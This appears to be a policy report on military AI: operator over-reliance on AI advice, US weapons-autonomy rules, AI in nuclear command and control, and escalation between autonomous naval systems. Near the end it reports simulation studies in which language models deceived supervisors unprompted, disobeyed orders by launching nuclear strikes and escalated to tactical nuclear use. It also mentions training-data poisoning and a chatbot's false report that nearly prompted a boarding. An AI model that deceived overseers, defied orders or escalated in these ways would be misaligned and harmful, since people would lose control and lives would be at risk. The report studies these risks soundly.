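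Harder images raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. Each practice round a person got right lowered it by about 1.1. These effects are small, but they would still matter to an army that makes thousands of identifications.

The results suggest that an introductory course on AI could leave operators more inclined to defer to AI than no course would. They don't prove this, because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, and those who already knew more may have differed in other ways. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

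A bigger difficulty is that changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The switching rates also combine correct and incorrect advice, so they measure reliance on AI, not how often AI misled someone. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. This is plausible for an untrained recruit, but less so for an operator with months of practice on one system, whose habits may be closer to those of the Patriot crews.

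### What a state can do by itself

The most direct remedy is to test a system in every kind of place it will operate, and to have a separate team try to fool it. Testing has to continue after deployment, because performance can drift as conditions change. Engineers should keep some test data away from the people who adjust the model. Otherwise, a good score may only show that they have fitted the model to the test.

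Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to check whether each new weapon is lawful before using it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. To judge whether an AI drone can distinguish soldiers from farmers, a lawyer needs to know how often it confuses them and in what terrain. A software update may change both, so a single review when the army buys the weapon is not enough.

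An army can also use less autonomy than a system offers. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can find and attack a target by itself, but an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. Requiring the operator's decision slows the attack somewhat and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. An army could instead let the drone attack without an operator's approval, but only within a small area and for a short time.

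Training should include cases in which the system is wrong, because a crew that has seen only correct alarms has had no practice in doubting one. Operators also need a way to stop the system and the authority to do so without waiting for a superior.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system during a battle. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch the system off on its own, so the Pentagon needs people who can understand the company's warning and act on it.

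### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*) and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

As Lawfare explains, the directive sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy needs an extra review before development. It does not ban any type of weapon. It requires testing and a means for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government has left that phrase vague on purpose, because it thinks the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is sensible for a rule that covers both missile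 defence and drones, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the Pentagon has broken the rule.

The 2023 revision turned a loosely defined review into a clear procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the aim was to give project managers "a green light", since they would now know which criteria to meet (Breaking Defense, 2023). Senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found little transparency about the process and thought that no weapon had ever gone through it. Congress has since added a provision on notification of waivers to the 2026 defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

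In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies. Congress has also been drafting rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a shorter House version that leaves more to the Pentagon, and considers their passage uncertain.

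The directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out. Its focus on weapons is another gap, because software such as Maven can help choose thousands of targets without firing at any of them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system too. Reviews would then cover more of the likely sources of error, but reviewers would have many more systems to examine.

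British policy shows how much a definition can change a rule's reach. In 2011, the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher level intent and direction", according to Air University. A rule based on that definition would have covered hardly any real weapons. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, by contrast, applies to AI throughout British defence, including systems that are not weapons.

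The Pentagon needs no foreign government's help to correct failures in how it applies its own guidance on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the department applies this guidance, which is not binding and is separate from Directive 3000.09. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their project's requirements did not match the guidance, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidance had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few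 to represent the department, and some were at an early stage.

### Where acting alone falls short

The incentive test includes only the losses that a state takes into account, and a state may ignore losses to civilians abroad. Suppose a system's errors cause losses of 2 a year to the army that uses it and 8 to foreign civilians, while proper testing costs 3. An army that considers only its own losses will not test the system, but one that gives the civilians' losses more than an eighth of the weight it gives its own will. Courts, legislators and journalists in its own country can push it to give them that weight, and so can the laws of war, which already require armed forces to take precautions to spare civilians. But the civilians' own government cannot test the system, so for that government the whole harm is β.

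In wartime, soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon to be tested. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that the pressure to cut tests short is greatest just before and during wars, and that fear of a rival's progress adds to it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Rushing a particular weapon into service may give a state an advantage, but haste does not always do so. CNAS notes that Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters during the Second World War, and that none of these technologies matured until after the war. A government can reduce the conflict between speed and testing by building test ranges and training testers in peacetime. It can also send a new system to the front with tight limits on its use and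 relax them as evidence comes in.

A state that buys AI weapons abroad has strong reason to test them but may lack a suitable test range, enough specialists or access to the training data. Even wealthy armed forces struggle to find AI experts, as the Pentagon's vacant posts suggest. Directive 3000.09 allows foreign sales that meet existing rules on technology security and disclosure. The Harvard clinic objects that the directive does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading.

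Buyers may also use a weapon in ways its maker did not intend. The Turkish company STM says a human operator should carry out the strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. A seller could provide test results, training and a list of conditions in which the system is unreliable. This requires a contract between two governments, or between a government and a company, but not a worldwide treaty.

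### What shared testing standards add

Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI. Common test methods would help buyers most. If a seller reports that a drone identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, the figure is of little use unless the buyer knows which vehicles, weather and decoys the test included. A standard could require sellers to report all three, and small states could share a test range that none of them could afford alone.

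Allies would also benefit from agreed tests of how well their systems identify friendly aircraft. When their forces fight together, each is exposed to the other's mistakes, as Britain was in 2003. The tests would let each check the other's systems without examining their code.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to cooperation on testing than cheating, because states gain little by cheating on a test they also rely on. An enemy could learn from a detailed test report where a system fails, so governments will share methods more readily than results. The June 2026 memorandum orders standard test methods for American national security AI, but it provides for publishing them only "where appropriate", and allies cannot adopt methods that are withheld from them.

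A shared standard can also give false confidence. Companies will adjust their systems to pass it, and a system that passes may still fail in a place the test did not cover. An army that buys a certified drone should therefore test it on its own roads, in its own weather and against its own vehicles before arming it.

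## AI in nuclear command and control

No government can test another country's nuclear warning system. AI creates two separate dangers. A state may let AI judge whether it is under attack, or even order retaliation. A state may also use AI to find a rival's missiles and submarines, and the rival may then fear losing them all in one strike. Keeping people in charge of every launch does not remove that fear, because it comes from satellites, sonar and the software that interprets their data.

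### Machine judgement in warning and launch

AI could help with most tasks in nuclear command and control, and some of that help would make war less likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the optimistic case. AI can process large amounts of sensor data quickly, which could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. It can also search a state's own command network for weaknesses.

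The first argument for pessimism is that automated systems make errors. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to a scare later that year, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

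Even a very accurate warning system needs a sceptical person to check its alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in a million and the system almost always detects it. It also raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. An alarm would then be ten times as likely to be false as real. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate to a tenth, half of all alarms would still be false.

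*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that engineers have little data with which to train or test AI for nuclear command. A model that performs well in simulations may therefore perform poorly in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model ignores certain threats, and the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis.

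A state that launches by mistake risks retaliation that could destroy it, so α is very large in the two-state model. A state that keeps people in the chain of command mainly gives up speed. Nearly every nuclear state therefore has its own reason to keep human control, whatever the others do.

But β is large too. Suppose three rivals each have the same small chance of launching by mistake, and a launch by any of them would mean war for all three. If one of them eliminates its own chance of a mistaken launch, it removes a third of the danger it faces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states depends on how carefully its adversaries handle their weapons, and a country without nuclear weapons depends entirely on other governments' care.

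### What the nuclear states have declared

The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest declarations. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the Biden administration's policy was to keep a person "in the loop" both in informing a decision to use nuclear weapons and in carrying it out. Britain and France affirmed human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because the declarations include "informing" decisions, they also cover warning and analysis, where Petrov's computer went wrong.

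In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement covers only the decision itself, so it would not rule out a president ordering a launch because he or she believed an AI system's false report of incoming missiles.

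None of these declarations settles how much human control is enough. An officer who has two minutes to confirm a machine's conclusion is involved in the decision but may add little to it. The declarations are also policy statements that a later government can withdraw, and outsiders would struggle to check whether states follow them. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renounce one.

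Schwartz and Horowitz list only four countries with such policies: China, France, Britain and the United States. Russia, which is not on the list, voted in December 2025 against the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a launch decision autonomously. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and is not legally binding.

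No nuclear state voted for the resolution, but that does not mean they all want to automate nuclear command. RSIS reports that Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan also abstained, arguing that the resolution overlooked AI risks outside nuclear command and differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports a broader US worry that a companion resolution on military AI would lead to centralised global control of the technology.

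Russia later seemed readier to talk. In November 2026, it was discussing with China and the United States a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. The three presidents met in Shenzhen eight days after that report. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that they agreed on statements about United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but lists no commitment on AI.

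A shared declaration to keep nuclear weapons under human control would be worth having. Most nuclear-armed governments would have little temptation to break it, because keeping human control is in their own interest. But a government that thinks its leaders and communications might not survive the first minutes of a war may be willing to give up that control.

### The case for automatic retaliation

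The Soviet Union had this fear and built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still working. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a bunker. Three officers there were to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). Some reports suggest that the system is still in place.

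Perimeter could make a war less likely in two ways. An enemy has less to gain from striking first if it knows that killing the leaders won't prevent retaliation. The leaders also have less reason to launch on an ambiguous alarm before they know whether it is real. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it lost most of its value as a deterrent, and its main benefit was probably to reassure Soviet leaders.

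The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi may not rule out a system like Perimeter. Perimeter left the final launch to officers, so a government could claim that humans still make the decision in such a system, even though a machine would have judged that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They argue that newer weapons leave so little time to detect an attack and respond that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Their concern is reasonable, but a country whose submarines can survive an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes. This may be why ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* concludes that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, while Russia does.

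Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more aggressive use of automation, in which a leader hands the launch decision to a computer to make a nuclear threat more believable. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out against another nuclear state would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Automating the launch may work the same way, because the leader gives up the chance to back down.

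Participants in three survey experiments in Britain read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the non-automated version of this threat, people kept control of the launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. Members of the public saw one version at random, while members of Parliament saw both in random order.

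The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the non-automated one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief in an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
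| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two left this sentence out because a real system might include an override. The omission may explain why the second survey found a weaker effect on willingness to defy the threat.

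The politicians thought an automated launch hardly more likely than an ordinary one, yet were less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain backing down to voters. The effect was small, at 0.18 of a point out of seven.

These results only weakly support a Dead Hand. The threat in the scenario is meant to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter was meant to avenge a nuclear attack, so the scenario does not test whether automatic retaliation deters a first strike. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, but in a real crisis a government might be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, which they think could raise the risk of nuclear use.

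Any advantage in a confrontation that a state gives up by keeping human control of its nuclear weapons is part of c, the safeguard's downside for that state. For a secure state, c is tiny beside the danger of destroying itself by accident. A leader who is losing a war might weigh the two differently and might want to give up human control, and other countries would share the danger.

### Locks against unauthorised use

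A safeguard on one country's nuclear weapons also protects its rivals, so a state can gain by helping an enemy adopt one. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962 to prevent unauthorized use. American officials also told the Soviet Union about the locks, hoping it would protect its own weapons similarly.

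The United States disclosed the idea and purpose of the locks, but it is doubtful that the Soviet Union received working locks or detailed designs. The common description of the United States sharing its locks with its enemy is therefore probably an overstatement. Sharing designs would have been awkward for both sides, because Soviet engineers might have learned how to bypass American locks, and the Soviet government would have had to wonder whether the United States could open any locks it supplied.

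The episode is therefore a better precedent for sharing ideas than for sharing equipment. A nuclear state could tell its rivals how it tests a warning model for false alarms without showing them the model or its sensors. This would help a rival that wants to avoid accidents, but it would not dissuade one that wants to automate.

### How better detection can undermine retaliation

In the 1950s, many people assumed that two countries with thermonuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in 1958, as Narang and Sagan recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. A weapon deters a first strike only if it can survive one. States have since relied heavily on hiding their missiles on submarines and trucks, and AI might help an enemy find them.

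Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and its rival could find and destroy half of them in a surprise attack. The other 50 are plenty for retaliation. If better analysis of satellite images lets the rival destroy 95, only five are left. At that rate, the country would need 1,000 launchers for 50 to survive, so better detection can start an arms race.

The country could instead plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attack lands. This is cheaper than building 900 launchers, but leaders would have perhaps half an hour between the first alarm and the first explosion, and less if the missiles came from a nearby submarine. The short time would give them more reason to let a machine judge whether the alarm is real. In this way, one state's progress in detection can lead another to automate its nuclear command.

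The fear can do damage even if it is mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore considers how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries will take with AI in the nuclear domain. A government that exaggerates its tracking abilities to impress voters or allies could frighten a rival as much as one that has the abilities it claims.

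An attacker and a defender can also draw opposite conclusions from the same odds. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Few attackers would accept that risk of retaliation from a submarine carrying dozens of warheads. But the defender has a 66% chance of losing all four submarines, and may put its forces on hair-trigger alert against an attack that its enemy is unlikely to launch.

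### Can AI make nuclear forces visible?

There are good reasons to doubt that detection will improve this much. Software can extract more from a recording, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so a navy hunting submarines has to rely largely on sound in a noisy ocean. It would also have to find all the submarines at about the same time, since sinking one would warn the rest.

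Mobile launchers are easier to see, but they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in the half hour a missile takes to cross an ocean. If the truck's direction is unknown and one warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to cover the area. Continuous tracking could cut that to one, but it would require satellites or drones that keep the truck constantly in view, and missiles that can change their aim in flight. The defender can make tracking harder by using tunnels, decoys and bad weather, and by using AI to plan when and where to move.

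Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Perry World House argues that this matters more for reducing nuclear risks than the speed of AI research does. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey in which a large majority of 85 experts from around the world believed that new technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Submarines are probably safe for some years, but a country that depends on a few dozen mobile launchers has more reason to worry.

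### Protecting a deterrent alone

A state can do a lot to protect its own nuclear forces without other states' consent, but a rival may find some of these measures threatening.

| Measure | How it protects retaliation | Why a rival may worry |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger silos and command bunkers | An attacker needs more warheads | Little reason, unless the bunkers seem meant for leaders who plan to strike first |
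| Submarines and mobile launchers | An attacker has to find them | Sending them out in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack |
| Decoys and concealment | An attacker wastes warheads | The rival may overestimate how many real missiles there are |
| More warheads | More of them survive | The state can also use them to strike first |
| Missile defence | Some attacking missiles never arrive | It could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike |
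| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm can start a war |

A government that wants to avoid frightening its rival should begin with bunkers, submarines and reliable communications. These make a first strike against it less attractive and add little to its own ability to carry one out. But they can be expensive and slow to build, which makes launch on warning tempting for a poorer state.

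One state's missile defences can weaken another state's ability to retaliate. If only five of a country's launchers survived an attack and each fired one missile, a defence that stops four missiles out of five would let only one through. In January 2025, Donald Trump announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defences. An American official may see it as protection against North Korea, while a Chinese official may see it as a way to intercept the missiles China has left after an American disarming strike.

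Limiting warheads and defences can therefore be a mutual-restraint problem. A direct limit on AI for detection would be hard to draft, because the same satellites and software are also used to track tanks, watch for missile tests and help verify arms control agreements. A limit on warheads is more practical, and reduces what an attacker can do with partial information. In the truck example, an attacker that used all 1,550 of its warheads could cover the areas around only 62 launchers.

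New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States had not formally responded by then (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to address Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

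Russia then said it would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This reciprocal restraint is fragile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer came without verification, and quotes a compliance report's finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, while the treaty was still in force. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that if both countries abandoned the limits, Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could. Yet both countries seem poised to deploy more weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

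At Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the three countries, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

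## Escalation when rival AI systems meet

A war between nuclear powers would probably begin with a smaller clash, and AI can make such a clash escalate too fast for people to stop. Uncrewed boats from two rival navies may pass every test and still provoke each other at sea, because neither navy can test its boats alongside the other's.

### An eight-minute crisis

Suppose states A and B patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats that steer themselves. Each navy has a decision-support system ashore that estimates the probability of an attack and recommends a response, which a duty officer approves or rejects. At 2 a.m., B's system puts the probability at 5%.

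| Time | What happens | How one state could break the chain alone | What signal it would need from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A's boat swerves towards one of B's boats to avoid a fishing net. | A could program its boats to stop instead of turning towards another navy's vessel. | B needs to know that A's boat is avoiding an obstacle. |
| 02:01 | B's software classifies the swerve as an approach and sends two more boats to block it. | B could require an officer's approval before its boats gather. | None |
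| 02:02 | A's boat detects three boats closing in and switches on the radar that aims its gun. | A could keep that radar off until an officer orders it on. | A needs to know that B's boats only mean to block the way. |
| 02:03 | B's system raises its estimate to 21% and recommends jamming A's radio links. The officer approves. | B's officer could refuse and ask for a camera image first. | B needs to know when A's boats use that radar. |
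| 02:04 | A loses contact with its boat. Its system classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and recommends launching armed drones. The officer approves. | A could send unarmed drones. | A needs to know that the jamming is only a warning. |
| 02:06 | B detects the drones. Its system raises the estimate to 57%, and B readies its missiles. | B could pull its boats back and stop jamming. | B needs to know that the drones are only looking for the lost boat. |
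| 02:07 | One of B's boats comes within 300 metres of A's boat, which fires, as A programmed it to do when it has no contact with its operators. B's estimate rises to 87%. | A could program boats that lose contact to hold their fire and go home. | None, because a message would arrive too late. |
| 02:08 | B's system recommends a missile strike on the ship that launched the drones. The officer has a minute to decide. | B could forbid strikes on crewed ships without an admiral's order. | B needs to know that nobody ordered the shot. |

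Both navies think they are defending themselves throughout. B's estimate of the chance of an attack rises because its engineers assumed that each of three events (the radar, the drones and the shot) is five times as likely during an attack as in peacetime. The odds start at 1 to 19, or 5%. Each event multiplies them by five, so they rise to 5 to 19 (21%), then 25 to 19 (57%), then 125 to 19 (87%).

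But B helped to cause all three events. It surrounded A's boat before the radar came on, and it jammed the boat before the drones took off and the gun fired. If a peaceful navy would have reacted the same way, these events are no evidence of an attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 5%. B's engineers can correct part of this error alone by making the system account for B's own actions. To correct the rest, they would need to know how A's boats react to being surrounded or jammed, and A has good reason to keep that secret from an enemy.

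Either state could have stopped the escalation alone at several points, but some safeguards have drawbacks. If A's boats never fire after losing contact, B can jam one and tow it away. Even if A is careful, it still faces most of the harm, as with the second sensor check in the two-state model.

The last message in the table would also be hard to send. A's officers may not know that their boat has fired, because B is jamming it, so they can't honestly tell B that the shot was a mistake. B would have to stop jamming before A could find out what happened.

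Financial markets have had a similar problem with speed. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, and it recovered much of the loss within minutes. Stock exchanges have since strengthened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. No comparable authority could halt two navies at once, so they would have to agree on a pause themselves.

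Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts a CNN story about a 2026 incident involving an AI error on only one side. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

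If the story is right, the United States stopped the chain of events alone, by having an experienced person check the machine's work. China apparently didn't know that the ship was under suspicion, so it had no chance to explain what was on board. The check came very late, though, and a boarding takes hours to prepare, whereas B's officer at 02:08 has only one minute.

### Language models in simulated crises

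Researchers have tested how language models, like the one in the cargo ship case, behave when they run a country in a crisis. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put a copy of the same model in charge of each of eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy chose from a list of actions ranging from trade deals to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. Some runs began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

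*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a study of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. All five tended to escalate at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Some escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. These models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

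Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. They studied a single model under pressure, not a contest between rivals. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors, which counts against the hope that more capable models would stop showing them.

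*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the study closest to the crisis in the strait because it made different models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it.

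At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. In 86% of the games, an accident escalated an action beyond what the model had chosen, so the simulation slightly resembles the strait case, where the shot was also unplanned.

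These results are worrying, but they don't show how often a real headquarters would go to war. The models had the authority to launch, whereas a real decision-support system advises officers, who also answer to lawyers, ministers and allies. Including nuclear strikes in a list of options may make a model more likely to choose one, especially if it was trained on novels and war games in which crises usually get worse. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation, where nobody dies.

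It is also unclear how much better people would do in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared more than 200 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models responded similarly overall but differed significantly in the actions they chose. The study used older models, and the experts' choices, like the models', put no real lives at risk.

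The simulations are most useful as a warning about taking advice from AI. If a model tends to recommend escalation, a hurried officer who defers to it may be a weak safeguard. An army can test its own model for this tendency, but Payne's games suggest that the outcome also depends on the rival's model.

### Rules for encounters at sea

Confidence-building measures give each side some of the signals in the last column of the table. The best-known naval example dates from 1972. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Both governments wanted to keep such incidents from starting a war without withdrawing their fleets.

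Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, for example by aiming guns at them. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Each side usually had to give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, which kept most complaints out of the newspapers.

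The agreement was easy to accept because it did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when the two fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean, both sides mostly kept to the rules. But rules meant to prevent accidents don't stop a government from causing a collision on purpose. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government regarded them as trespassers.

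*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Its ideas include marking such systems and keeping them out of certain areas. Marking, off-limits areas and notification would address different parts of the crisis in the strait.

With marking, B's officers would know that A's boat has no crew. They might then be readier to believe that a shot was a malfunction, and might take the loss of an uncrewed boat less seriously. In June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran that he considered disproportionate to the shooting down of an uncrewed American drone. But a rival could also use the mark to identify boats it can seize without a fight. China took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it a few days later.

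Notification would mean that A tells B when its boats will patrol and roughly how they signal a change of course. B's system could then predict the swerve at 02:00. A might refuse to say when its boats switch on their radar or open fire, but it could safely announce some of its rules. For example, announcing that its boats fire back if fired at would make an attack less likely.

Agreed zones would keep the boats apart. They are the most reliable of these measures because they prevent encounters that a boat could misread, and both sides can see a boat that enters the zone. They may also be the hardest to negotiate in a disputed strait, where a government could fear that staying out would weaken its claim to the water.

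All these measures require both sides to take part. If only A marks its boats, A still can't tell what B's unmarked boats are. But getting both sides to take part is mostly a coordination problem, because a navy that sends honest signals avoids accidents that would harm it too.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began with AI incidents in general, not encounters at sea. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during those talks, according to Global Times' *China,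 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

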